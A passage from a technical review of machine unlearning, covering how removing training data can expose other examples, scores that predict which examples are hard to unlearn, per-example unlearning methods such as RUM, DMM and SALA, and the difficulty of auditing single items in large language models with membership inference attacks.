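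A later study, *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026), did find an increase after retraining. It used a population attack to guess which photos a model had trained on. On CIFAR-10, the share of retained photos that the attack identified as training data rose from 80.27% in the original model to 90.87% in the retrained one. On three other image datasets, the share rose by 7 to 11 percentage points. These figures cover only retained photos, so part of the increase could come from the attack flagging more photos of every kind, including ones the model never trained on.

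Someone who can query the model both before and after unlearning has a further advantage. Suppose a photo's logit follows $N(2,1)$ in models that trained on it and $N(0,1)$ in models that didn't. One model's output then gives an AUC of 92.1%, and the average of two independent models' outputs gives 97.7%, because averaging halves the variance. An approximately unlearned model is a modified copy of the original, so its output adds less independent information, but the change in output may itself be a clue. Fu and colleagues built an attack that uses both models' outputs to sort photos into forgotten, retained and unseen. On retained photos, it was up to 22.7% more accurate than the best attack on either model alone. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out that people who request a removal may also have used the model before and after, and so can learn more about whose data stayed.

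An auditor can also test retained photos one at a time. RULI's shadow models include some that trained on a photo and then unlearned only other photos. If the tester uses their outputs in place of those from models that unlearned the photo, RULI's ratio for privacy leakage becomes

$$\frac{p(o_U\mid\text{remained})}{p(o_U\mid\text{held out})}$$

To find out whether unlearning made the photo more exposed, the tester would also have to run the attack on models retrained with the photo still in the training data.

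### The privacy onion effect

Removing some examples can expose others even when the removal is perfect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) ran the LiRA attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, then retrained them without the 5,000 photos that were easiest to detect. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had originally detected 1.5% of all training photos, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that stayed. After retraining, it detected 0.6% of those 45,000.

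They ruled out several simple explanations:

- **Noise.** Two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photos.
- **A smaller dataset.** Removing 5,000 random photos left the attack about as successful as before. (This fits poorly with the increase that Fu and colleagues saw after retraining, though they used a different kind of attack.)
- **Limited capacity.** If memorizing the outliers had used up room in the network, any other outliers should have done so too. But adding 5,000 randomly labelled photos from CIFAR-100 did not protect the remaining photos.
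- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicate photos.

Their explanation is that an unusual photo can have a low memorization score because the data contains others like it. For example, if only two photos in the data show a cat in a dinosaur costume, a model trained on both might recognize the first as a cat 100% of the time, and a model trained on only the second might still do so 90% of the time. The first photo's memorization score is the difference, 0.10. Once the second photo is removed, the score compares models trained on the first photo with models trained on neither. If those models are right 100% and 20% of the time, the first photo's score rises to 0.80, even though the photo itself hasn't changed.

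To test this, Carlini and colleagues measured the attack's accuracy on one photo in models trained without each of the other photos, then identified the 25 photos whose absence exposed it most. For ten photos that had become much more exposed in the main experiment, removing all 5,000 outliers raised the attack's accuracy from 71% to 90%, and removing just the 25 chosen photos raised it to about 82%. The same 25-photo procedure raised accuracy only from 67% to 71% for ten random photos, and from 51% to 57% for ten that had seemed safe. The effect is therefore local, and strong for a minority of photos.

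A membership inference test applies to one model and one training set, so a photo that passes an audit today may fail after other people have their data removed. An operator might refuse or ignore a removal request because no attack can detect the photo, and later removals could then expose it. Retraining without the photo would prevent this, because the photo would no longer be in the training data. It is less clear what happens to a photo that an approximate method has only partly removed, since the onion experiments always trained from scratch.

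Carlini and colleagues also describe a deliberate version, in which an attacker asks for the removal of examples chosen to expose someone else's. This would be difficult in practice because the attacker would need the right to remove the relevant photos and a good estimate of which removals would expose the target. Carlini and colleagues used a very large number of models to make their estimates.

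### Personal data in language models

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, report a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned models such as GPT-2-XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses, each exactly once. When they removed some addresses and retrained, other addresses became extractable, meaning the model produced them in response to ordinary web text. However, training involves randomness, and they also found that the set of addresses a model can produce changes throughout training, so a newly extractable address isn't necessarily a consequence of the removal. Checking a particular case would require repeating the training on unchanged data as well.

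Borkar and colleagues also found that some addresses were not extractable soon after the model had trained on them, but became extractable after it trained on other text. Names shared between the two texts caused most of these cases. When they deleted text that overlapped with 177 such addresses from the later training data, all but 10 were no longer extractable. Further training on a retain set could presumably also make a retained address extractable, though their experiment did not include an approximate unlearning method.

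### Which retained items are at risk?

Unlearning some items can also make a model forget others. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on news articles and private details from Enron emails, then unlearned 20% of the private details. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 14.5% of direct questions about the details. After unlearning with gradient ascent, it correctly answered 0.49% of questions about the details it was meant to forget and 0.43% of those about the rest.

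Chen and colleagues consider some of this spread useful because they treat the other 80% as private data that the operator would also like to remove but hasn't found. If those details were supposed to stay, the same result would be almost total over-forgetting. However, all the questions followed one template, so gradient ascent may simply have taught the model not to answer questions of that form. Brief fine-tuning on 50 examples brought back about 54% of the requested details and 55% of the others, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving the answers rather than lost them.

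Chen and colleagues looked for what predicted the uneven spread. For each unrequested detail, they measured how much its log-probability fell. The drop had almost no correlation with closeness in the network of who emailed whom (−0.05). It correlated much more strongly with gradient similarity, the dot product of the detail's gradient and the average gradient of the requested details (0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO).

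Some of this follows from how gradient ascent works. If $g_F$ is the average gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_j$ the gradient on a retained item $j$, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on that item by

$$\ell_j(\theta+\eta g_F)-\ell_j(\theta)\approx\eta\,g_F\cdot g_j$$

A large positive dot product therefore means that the first step will push the retained item in the same direction as the forgotten ones. In the experiment, this starting value was still informative after many steps. An operator could compute it for every retained item before unlearning and check the highest-ranked items afterwards. This check would miss some affected items, since a correlation of 0.73 explains about half of the variation and 0.55 less than a third. The evidence is also indirect, because the methods used news articles to protect retained knowledge, and the unrequested details were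 not in those articles.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, tried to predict damage without gradients. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set from two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other passages about the same topic, and smallest on other topics. With gradient ascent on the larger model, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose by factors of 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42 respectively. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points. NPO did far less damage than gradient ascent.

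Their prediction target was the damage to an evaluation set $e$ relative to the forgetting achieved on the forget set $f$:

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

A value of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the evaluation set was damaged as much as the forget set. The average factors above give about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. The predictor used 80 features of the texts, such as their length and variety. The most informative feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the evaluation set and the forget set. Evaluation sets closer to the forget set were damaged more. Chen and colleagues had found that similarity of internal representations was a fairly weak predictor of damage, with a correlation of at most 0.36. However, their items were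 all short personal details, which probably differed less in meaning than Wikipedia topics do.

On a topic kept out of training, the best predictor for each combination of model and method explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage. But an operator wouldn't know in advance which predictor that would be. For gradient ascent on the smaller model, the predictor that did best in cross-validation explained 87% of the variation there but only 50% on the new topic. Su and colleagues also report inconsistent rank correlations between predicted and actual damage for UNDIAL, a method that trains a model on adjusted versions of its own outputs. They give 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place and 0.59 for the larger model in another, apparently from the same kind of test.

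The predictions also apply to whole sets of passages. Unlearning a forget set with a low predicted $\rho$ could still seriously damage one retained passage if the other 49 in its set were unharmed.

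## Can hard examples be predicted and treated differently?

An operator who knew in advance which examples would end far from their targets could treat those examples separately, or retrain the model when a request consisted mostly of hard ones. The memorization score helps predict which examples will be hard for image classifiers, but estimating it takes many training runs, which would require far too much compute for a large language model. Researchers have therefore looked for difficulty scores that need only the model itself.

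### Memory removal difficulty

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, borrow the idea from neuroscience that a minor brain injury tends to disrupt recent memories more than long-established ones. They add a little random noise to a language model's parameters and measure how much the probability of a text changes. If the probability hardly changes, they expect the text to be hard to unlearn.

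Let $P_t(\theta)$ be the log-probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $t$ of a text. With random noise $\delta$, memory removal difficulty is

$$\mathrm{MRD}(x)=\left|\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_{t}\frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|$$

A low MRD means that a text is hard to remove, despite the name. Suppose a text has a single token with a log-probability of −2.0. If noise lowers this to −2.1 on average, MRD is 0.05. If noise lowers it to −3.0 on average, MRD is 0.5, and the text counts as easier to remove.

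Feng and colleagues prove that for small amounts of noise, MRD depends on how the log-probability curves around the current parameters. The slope drops out because noise in opposite directions cancels. But their algorithm takes the absolute value for each random draw before averaging, which prevents the cancellation. With little noise, the computed number therefore mostly reflects the slope, so it may rank texts differently from the quantity in the theorem.

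By this measure, simple and common sentences such as "The cat is sleeping" are hard to unlearn, and rare or complicated ones are easier. This seems to contradict the result for photos, where atypical, heavily memorized examples were harder. Much of the conflict comes from how the goal of unlearning is defined. In their experiments on variation between texts, Feng and colleagues unlearned each text until the model's memorization of it fell below a threshold shared by all texts. Any model trained on English can predict most of a common sentence, so getting below the threshold means damaging ordinary knowledge of English. Under the retraining standard, such a sentence needs almost no change. A low MRD may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to make the model forget a text more than that standard requires.

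They propose unlearning the easy texts first and gradually moving on to harder ones, and they report that this made existing methods faster and more effective. They also found that NPO usually did better than gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, but did worse on some texts. A comparison of two methods can therefore depend on which texts the tester chose.

### Circuit-guided difficulty

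Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, instead examine which parts of the model produce an answer. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that contribute most to a particular output. They compute their score, CUD, in three steps:

1. Use trial unlearning to find texts whose loss rises a lot and texts whose loss stays low. Repeat this five times and keep only the texts that come up every time.
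2. Extract the circuits for these easy and hard texts from the original model.
3. Extract the circuit for the text in question and measure its similarity to the easy circuit, $s_E$, and to the hard one, $s_H$.

The score is

$$\mathrm{CUD}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

CUD runs from 0, when a text's circuit matches the easy circuit, to 1, when it matches the hard one. A text with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33. Cheng and colleagues present CUD as a score that an operator can compute before unlearning. The operator can do the third step then, but the first step requires unlearning the same model repeatedly.

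Cheng and colleagues tested the score by using it to pick an easy and a hard forget set from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They measured forgetting as 100 minus the percentage of word overlap with the original answers. Averaged over four unlearning methods, forgetting was 57.8 for TOFU's default forget set, 61.1 for the easy set and 43.7 for the hard set. With NPO, forgetting was 18.3 points lower on the hard set than on the default set. The score also worked for methods that they had not used to choose the easy and hard texts. However, they give only one value from before unlearning, 22.0, so the hard set may have started with a lower value.

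The circuits for hard texts relied more on the model's later layers and on direct connections to its output. CUD was almost uncorrelated with text length (−0.02), so it isn't just a measure of length.

### Two scores that disagree

Cheng and colleagues also computed MRD for the TOFU texts and rescaled it so that a higher number meant a harder text, as with CUD. The correlation between the two scores was −0.27, so texts that scored higher on one tended to score slightly lower on the other. Each score accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the other. Two measures of the same property would have a strong positive correlation.

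At least one of the scores could be poor, but the disagreement also suggests that "difficulty" is not a single property of a text. A text can be hard to forget because its loss has a long way to rise, or because many other texts support the same answer. The first kind of text needs stronger unlearning, while for the second, it may be right for the model to keep giving the answer. Neither formula includes the output of a retrained model, so neither can distinguish these cases. Researchers could test the scores directly on TOFU by training models without the forgotten authors and checking which score better predicts how far each answer ends up from its target.

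### Splitting the forget set

Even an imperfect score may help an operator decide how to treat an example. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proposed the refined-unlearning meta-algorithm (RUM), which divides the forget set by memorization score and unlearns the parts one after another. At each step, RUM treats the parts not yet unlearned as retained data.

They tested RUM on 3,000 CIFAR-10 photos: the 1,000 least memorized, the 1,000 with memorization scores closest to 0.5 and the 1,000 most memorized. They unlearned the least memorized photos first. As a control, they split the same 3,000 photos into three random parts. The table shows ToW, which combines the accuracy gaps between the unlearned model and a retrained one and equals 1 when there are no gaps.

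| Method | All photos at once | Three random parts | Three parts by memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| l1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Splitting the photos at random made every method worse, some slightly and some by a lot, so the improvement came from grouping photos by how strongly they were memorized, not from working in smaller steps. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorized photos alone, training further on the retain set for the middle group, and applying SalUn to the most memorized. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ worked best for all three groups, and grouping raised its ToW from 0.861 to 0.921. A proxy for memorization that takes less compute, based on the model's confidence during training, gave similar improvements.

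Part of SalUn's improvement came from later steps correcting earlier ones. SalUn over-forgot the least memorized photos, then accuracy on them recovered while the model unlearned the other two groups. The recovery is welcome for photos that a retrained model would recognize, but it also means that the model's behavior on an example can change again after the step that unlearned it. Reversing the order of the groups left ToW about the same but could change the result of a membership inference attack.

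Zhao and colleagues judged RUM by average accuracy and a pooled attack, so their results don't show whether individual photos reached their targets. A later test suggests that many did not. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, ran RUM on random CIFAR-10 forget sets. RUM had a ToW of 0.94, but the per-example attack RULI was right about 85% of the time.

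### Choosing texts by their own scores

In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) chose how to treat each text separately and updated that choice during unlearning. They worked with the GPT-Neo family of language models and 200-token passages that the models were known to reproduce. They measured memorization as the share of tokens in a passage that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scores about 33% on average for passages it has never seen.

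Earlier work stopped gradient ascent when the forget set's average score fell to this level. When Bărbulescu and Triantafillou did this with 32 passages, five still scored above 60%, while eight had fallen below 10%.

Their alternative, selective gradient ascent, recalculates every passage's score after each pass through the data. The next pass applies gradient ascent only to passages that score above a chosen limit. If all scores are below the limit but the average is still too high, it continues with the most memorized passages. Their variant, TAU, begins with a few rounds of selective ascent. It then trains a copy of the model on the forget set, records how the parameters move, and moves the original parameters in the opposite direction.

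In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, an average of 4.6 out of 16 passages ended with a score below 15% or above 60% after ordinary gradient ascent, compared with 4.0 after TAU and 1.0 after selective ascent. With 2.7 billion parameters, the averages were 7.0, 4.0 and 0.8. Selective ascent barely affected the 1.3-billion-parameter model's dialogue quality, but it lowered the dialogue score of a 125-million-parameter model from 10.3 to 1.9.

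Selective ascent adapts to how memorized a passage is, but it uses the same acceptable range for all passages. A model that never saw a particular copy of a standard software licence might still predict 70% of its tokens, while a model that never saw a list of phone numbers might predict 5%. Selective ascent would lower the model's accuracy on the licence too much and could stop too early on the phone numbers.

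### Stopping each example at its own target

Hayes and colleagues gave each example its own target in their 2024 experiment with random strings in PaLM 2. The target was the string's average log-probability in models that had never trained on it. At each step of gradient ascent, they included only the strings whose log-probability was still above their target, and they stopped once more than half of the strings had dropped out.

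Many strings kept becoming less likely after they had dropped out, and at the end U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. This happened because raising the loss on one string also raises it on others with similar gradients. If a string's own gradient raises its loss by 1 unit and each of 50 other strings raises it by 0.2, dropping the string reduces the total increase only from 11 units to 10.

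An operator can therefore choose which examples go into an update, but not which ones it affects. Random strings are probably an extreme case because they resemble each other, and unrelated texts should interfere with each other less. The 75% also includes strings that were still being unlearned, since nearly half could still have been above their targets when the process ended.

A stopping rule also cannot correct an overshoot, because it can remove a string from the next update but cannot raise the string's probability again.

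### Predicting what a retrained model would output

Georgiev and colleagues do correct overshoots, by training the model towards a target output instead of away from the original one. They first tested this in 2024 with outputs from actual retrained models, a procedure they call oracle matching. For each photo $x$ in the forget set and in a sample of the retain set, the model minimizes

$$\left(f_x(\theta)-\text{target}_x\right)^2$$

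where $f_x(\theta)$ is its current output. If updates on other photos push the output past the target, this loss pushes it back.

KLoM scores measure how far a model's outputs on each photo are from those of retrained models. Oracle matching produced scores close to those of full retraining with less than 5% of the compute. Retraining from scratch had to run for more than 60% of its usual length to do as well on the forget set. Sampling retained photos equal to about 4% of the training data was enough for the model to match retrained models on most of the other retained photos too.

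Georgiev and colleagues used a small linear model to show why training a model to unlearn has to include the forgotten examples. They fitted the model to 100 points and removed five. Less than 0.01% of the required parameter change lay in directions that the retained points covered, so matching the correct outputs on only those points made almost no progress. Matching the outputs on all 100 points worked quickly.

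Oracle matching needs the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to replace. Datamodel matching, or DMM, predicts its outputs instead. A datamodel gives every training example $i$ a weight $\beta_i(x)$, which estimates how much including that example raises the output on photo $x$. The predicted target is

$$\text{target}_x=f_x(\theta_0)-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original parameters. Suppose a forgotten photo has a margin of 8, its own weight is 3, and two similar photos in the forget set have weights of 1 and 0.5. Its target is then 3.5. DMM fine-tunes the model towards these targets.

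In tests on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, DMM's KLoM scores came close to those of full retraining and beat those of every earlier gradient-based method tested. The model's outputs on some retained and new photos were still far from their targets. The largest errors were on retained photos, perhaps because the fine-tuning reversed some of the original overfitting.

These results depend on accurate weights. When Georgiev and colleagues used only each photo's weight for itself, which corresponds to its memorization score, DMM's predictions were as good as before for random forget sets but worse for non-random ones, especially for the worst-predicted photos. In the example above, using only that weight would have given a target of 5 instead of 3.5. A person's own photos are likely to resemble each other, so real requests may often involve non-random sets.

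Estimating the weights also takes a lot of compute. Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random subsets of the data to do this. They leave this training out of their compute figures because an operator does it once and can reuse the weights for later requests. But if each training run takes about as much compute as retraining, even using 1,000 models saves no compute until the operator has handled more than 1,000 requests. An approximation called TRAK takes about a thousandth of the compute. It gave worse KLoM scores, though still better than those of the earlier methods.

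A simpler version, DM-Direct, skips fine-tuning and subtracts the predicted effect of the forget set from the original model's outputs. It also had good KLoM scores, even though it keeps the original parameters and all the information they contain about the forgotten photos.

### A target distribution for each example

Matching one target output is not quite enough, because retrained models' outputs vary, and a lack of variation would reveal which models had been unlearned. SALA, a method published by Xiao and colleagues in November 2026, addresses this by adding a second loss to an existing unlearning method. Each photo has a target distribution, taken from models trained without the photo if it is to be forgotten and with it if it is to be retained. For each run, SALA picks a random point near the middle of that distribution and pulls the output towards it.

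Distribution non-overlap (DNO) compares the distribution of a photo's outputs after unlearning with the distribution after retraining. It is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. The table shows results for random forget sets from CIFAR-10, with SALA added to SalUn.

| Method | ToW | DNO | RULI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.06 | 50.0% |
| SCRUB | 0.92 | 0.36 | 68.7% |
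| RUM | 0.94 | 0.78 | 85.4% |
| SalUn | 0.95 | 0.90 | 92.4% |
| SALA, targets from 64 shadow models | 0.97 | 0.14 | 52.2% |
| SALA, targets from one training run | 0.98 | 0.25 | 56.0% |

Ranking SCRUB, RUM and SalUn by ToW gives the reverse of their ranking by DNO or by resistance to the attack. SALA did well on all three measures, and on ImageNet it also reduced RULI's accuracy against SalUn from 92.3% to 52.4%. However, the exact attack figures depend on the setup. The paper that introduced RULI reported only about 53% for SCRUB on random photos.

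DNO compares outputs photo by photo, but the table gives its average over photos and over their roles as forgotten and retained, so a few photos could still be badly wrong. SALA's stopping rule also allows this, because it is met when, for example, 95% of the photos are within a set distance of their chosen points. The same test is applied to a subset of hard photos. Xiao and colleagues' proof of a bound for each photo relies on the stronger assumption that each photo would be close enough in 95% of runs. If the same 5% of photos miss in every run, the stopping rule can be met even though the bound doesn't hold for them.

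SALA took 53 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,626 for retraining, but this excludes the time to train the 64 shadow models. A version that needs less compute estimates the targets while training the original model. It first trains on all the data, then trains two copies on separate halves and merges them. Each photo's "without" target comes from the copy that didn't train on its half. For CIFAR-10, the average "without" outputs had a correlation of 0.92 with those from shadow models. But the photo was still in that copy's training data during the first stage, and an operator can't use the procedure on a model that is already trained.

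Xiao and colleagues also use the same target for a photo in every request, regardless of what else is in the forget set. The datamodel experiments suggest this will work less well when someone removes several similar photos together.

### Leaving examples out

At the other extreme, an operator could leave an easy example alone. RUM did nothing for its least memorized photos, and Kleiman and colleagues turned this into a general procedure in 2025. They estimate each training example's influence, drop the lowest-ranked examples from both the forget set and the retain set, and run an existing unlearning method on the rest. This cut running time by up to about 50%, with little change in accuracy.

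The estimates can take more time to compute than they save. The slowest version took about 25,500 seconds on CIFAR-10, while skipping examples saved about 20 seconds when unlearning a whole class. At that rate, the operator would need more than 1,200 requests to make up the time. A faster version uses gradients recorded during the original training and adds almost no computation, but it only works if someone kept those gradients.

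The privacy evidence is weak because it comes from pooled scores. The attacks that Kleiman and colleagues used were right about 51% of the time on CIFAR-10 whether the method unlearned the whole forget set or skipped the bottom 60% of it. Skipping those examples did not lower the unlearning competition's forgetting score, but that score started at only 0.019 out of 1, so it had almost no room to fall.

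Their retraining tests also support skipping far fewer photos than the 30,000 in the bottom 60% of the training data. The best influence estimate found about 5,000 CIFAR-10 photos that a model could still classify after training without them.

Skipped examples may also become exposed later through the onion effect. The two photos of cats in dinosaur costumes described earlier each have a memorization score of only 0.10 as long as the other stays in the data. If both owners ask for removal and the operator scores each photo separately, the operator may skip both, although removing them together should lower accuracy by 80 points.

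Kleiman and colleagues also tested a filter that skips a photo only if a similar one remains in the retain set. This would prevent the mistake when both requests arrive together. But they preferred influence estimates, because models retrained without the photos those estimates selected classified them more reliably. Neither filter helps if the second owner requests removal a year later. To catch that case, the operator would have to check the first photo again after every removal, which means keeping a photo its owner asked to have erased.

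## Can single items be audited in large language models?

The strongest per-example tests use dozens or hundreds of shadow models, which is practical only for small models. If training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, as the estimate quoted earlier suggests, 128 shadow models of that size would cost more than $12.8 billion. Retraining the model once without the text would cost far less.

The problem mainly concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model trains on most of its text. Testing the removal of a text from the much smaller fine-tuning data only requires repeating the fine-tuning, which is why the PaLM 2 experiment could use 40 models.

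### Strong attacks on small language models

Membership inference attacks on pretrained language models often do little better than guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the attacks were too weak or the models revealed little. They trained more than 4,000 models on web text, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. They trained each shadow model on a random half of the texts, so about 64 of the 128 training sets included any given text.

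The attack worked only weakly. On models trained with a single pass through an amount of text suited to their size, as is common in pretraining, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. More shadow models would probably not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2% in a test on a model with 140 million parameters.

Training on the same texts repeatedly made them much easier to detect. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through 7 million texts to 0.797 after ten. With only 524,000 texts, it was 0.604 after one pass, 0.944 after three and almost 1 after 13. Fine-tuning often means several passes through a small dataset, so a test that works on fine-tuning data may not work on pretraining data.

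The results for single texts were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues calculated LiRA's membership probability for 16.8 million texts, each in about 64 models that had trained on it. The average was 0.543, only slightly above 0.5, where the attack can't tell whether a model trained on the text. For a single text, the standard deviation across models averaged 0.143. If a text had this average and standard deviation and its probabilities followed a bell curve, the attack would wrongly call it a non-member in about 38% of the models that had trained on it.

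Part of this variation comes from the order of the training data, since texts that came late in training were easier to detect. An operator who recorded the order could train the shadow models in the same order, which might make the results more stable but wouldn't reduce the cost.

### When an attack finds nothing

If an operator unlearns a text from the largest of these models and the attack then fails to detect it, the attack would probably have failed before the unlearning too. If the attack's scores for members and non-members followed two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.553 the attack would detect about 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The other 98.4% would pass the audit even if nobody had tried to remove them. An auditor should therefore run the attack on the original model first, because a failure after unlearning is informative only if the attack could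 detect that text before.

An attack may also fail because there is little to remove. A model trained on a text once among millions of others may end up almost the same as one never trained on it. The 2025 results make this plausible for many texts, because using 128 shadow models makes it less likely that the attack was too weak. It can't be true of every text, though, since many had an average membership probability above 0.6. LiRA also uses only the model's loss, and an auditor with access to the model's internals might find traces that the loss doesn't reveal.

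### Extraction, membership and retraining

An auditor can ask whether someone can get the model to produce a text, whether someone can tell that the text was in the training data, and whether the model behaves on the text as a model retrained without it would. Only the third question tests whether the model meets the standard for unlearning, and the answers to the three can differ.

Hayes and colleagues found many texts that an attacker could detect but not extract. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 of which were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to continue with the next 50. Even the easiest of the 713 had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt, so someone would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the continuation once.

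A successful extraction doesn't prove that unlearning failed, because a model retrained after a text was removed may still produce it. Liu and colleagues found this when they deleted only exact copies.

A text can also be hard to extract and still be far from its target, like the over-forgotten BBC articles in the MUSE experiments.

Confirming that an unlearned model matches a retrained one is especially difficult. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that agreement on a finite set of prompts doesn't establish that the two models have the same distribution. They also distinguish between suppressing an answer, deleting a record and preventing the record from influencing later behaviour, and argue that each needs its own evidence.

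### A score from one shadow model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, propose a score that needs only one shadow model. Interpolated approximate measurement, or IAM, places each example on a scale from 0, for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the example, to 1, for a model that has fully learned it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Record the confidence $p$ that the shadow model, which never trained on the example, gives to it. Do the same for the original model. Convert both to responses, $r=-\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out confidences close to 1. A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.37, and 0.99 becomes 4.6. (The actual formula includes two small constants that keep the responses finite.)
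2. Mark $m$ evenly spaced levels from the shadow model's response to the original model's.
3. Fit a distribution of plausible responses around each level except the last. For level $i$, calculate $q_i$, the probability that the unlearned model's response is higher than a random draw from that distribution.
4. Average these probabilities, with more weight on the higher levels:

$$s=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i\,q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i}$$

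Suppose the shadow model's response is 1, the original model's is 4, and there are four levels. If the unlearned model's response is 2, the three probabilities might be 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. The score is then (0.95 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.05)/6 = 0.35. Wang and colleagues used 100 levels.

One shadow model can't show how much the response to an example varies between models. IAM instead uses how much one model's responses vary between examples. Wang and colleagues prove that the two variances have the same upper limit, but this doesn't mean they are equal.

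The formula also works poorly for examples that the model barely memorized. If the shadow model and the original model respond to such an example almost identically, all the levels are nearly equal. An unlearned model that also responds this way scores around 0.5, even though it is behaving correctly.

IAM can't detect over-forgetting in the forget set either. In the example above, an unlearned response of 1 would match the shadow model exactly, and the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.05 and 0, for a score of 0.1. A response of −3 would be far too low, but it would score about 0, which looks better. The "over-unlearning" that Wang and colleagues report refers to damage to retained examples.

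The main accuracy test of IAM used image classifiers retrained without 500 random photos and checked whether IAM scored the removed photos lower than the retained ones. With one shadow model, IAM's AUC was 67% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on CIFAR-100, compared with 63% and 88% for LiRA.

The researchers also tested IAM on partial removal, which has no obvious correct score. They took models that had never seen the original training set, trained them on it and saved 20 checkpoints. They gave every photo a "true" score of 1/20 at the first checkpoint, 2/20 at the second, and so on. IAM's rank correlation with these scores was 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on CIFAR-100. But models learn typical photos sooner than mislabelled ones, so the photos at one checkpoint shouldn't all have the same score. Some of the disagreement may come from the assigned scores rather than from IAM.

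The test on a language model used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on BBC news articles and then retrained without about a third of them. The shadow model was a different language model with 1.3 billion parameters. IAM distinguished removed from retained articles with an AUC of 93.6%, compared with 87.5% for the loss alone. It also detected two fake removals, in which the researchers changed only the prompt, not the parameters. The supposedly removed articles scored about 0.9.

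Scores for single articles were harder to interpret. After real retraining, the removed articles had an average score of 0.33 (standard deviation 0.18) and the retained ones 0.84 (standard deviation 0.22), so an article with a score of 0.6 could plausibly belong to either group. For image classifiers, Wang and colleagues treated scores above 0.1 as a sign of under-forgetting. The same threshold would wrongly flag most of the correctly removed articles.

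### The share of a set that was forgotten

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that membership attacks are unsuited to auditing unlearning. Such an attack learns to distinguish training examples from unseen ones, but an auditor applies it to unlearned examples, whose features inside the network may resemble neither. If the attack fails, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model has forgotten the example.

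This is a fair objection to attacks built without using unlearned examples. It is weaker against U-LiRA and RULI, because their shadow models also go through the unlearning method. Sun and colleagues' theorem adds a term for the mismatch to an upper limit on the attack's error. The actual error may be well below that limit, so the theorem does not prove their claim that the error caused by the mismatch is unavoidable.

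Their own method, statistical membership inference (SMI), estimates what share of the forget set the model has forgotten. It treats the features of the forget set, $\mathcal F_u$, as a mixture of the features of training examples, $\mathcal F_m$, and those of unseen examples, $\mathcal F_n$:

$$\mathcal F_u\approx(1-\rho)\,\mathcal F_m+\rho\,\mathcal F_n$$

If a feature averages 10 on training examples, 4 on unseen examples and 5 on the forget set, the estimated share $\rho$ is 5/6. SMI matches the spread of many features rather than one average, and a more accurate version, SMI-M, compares the distributions in more detail. Neither version needs shadow models. On CIFAR-100, SMI-M took about four seconds, while training one shadow model took 41 minutes.

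But SMI's mixture cannot represent examples that resemble neither group, although the possibility of such examples was the main argument against membership attacks. An over-forgotten example can be less familiar to the model than any unseen one, and SMI would still treat it as a combination of "seen" and "unseen".

SMI-M's scale is also inaccurate. A fully retrained model has forgotten the whole forget set, so it should score 100%, but SMI-M's estimates for retrained image classifiers ranged from 90% to 94%. Its estimates for SCRUB ranged from 62% to 78%.

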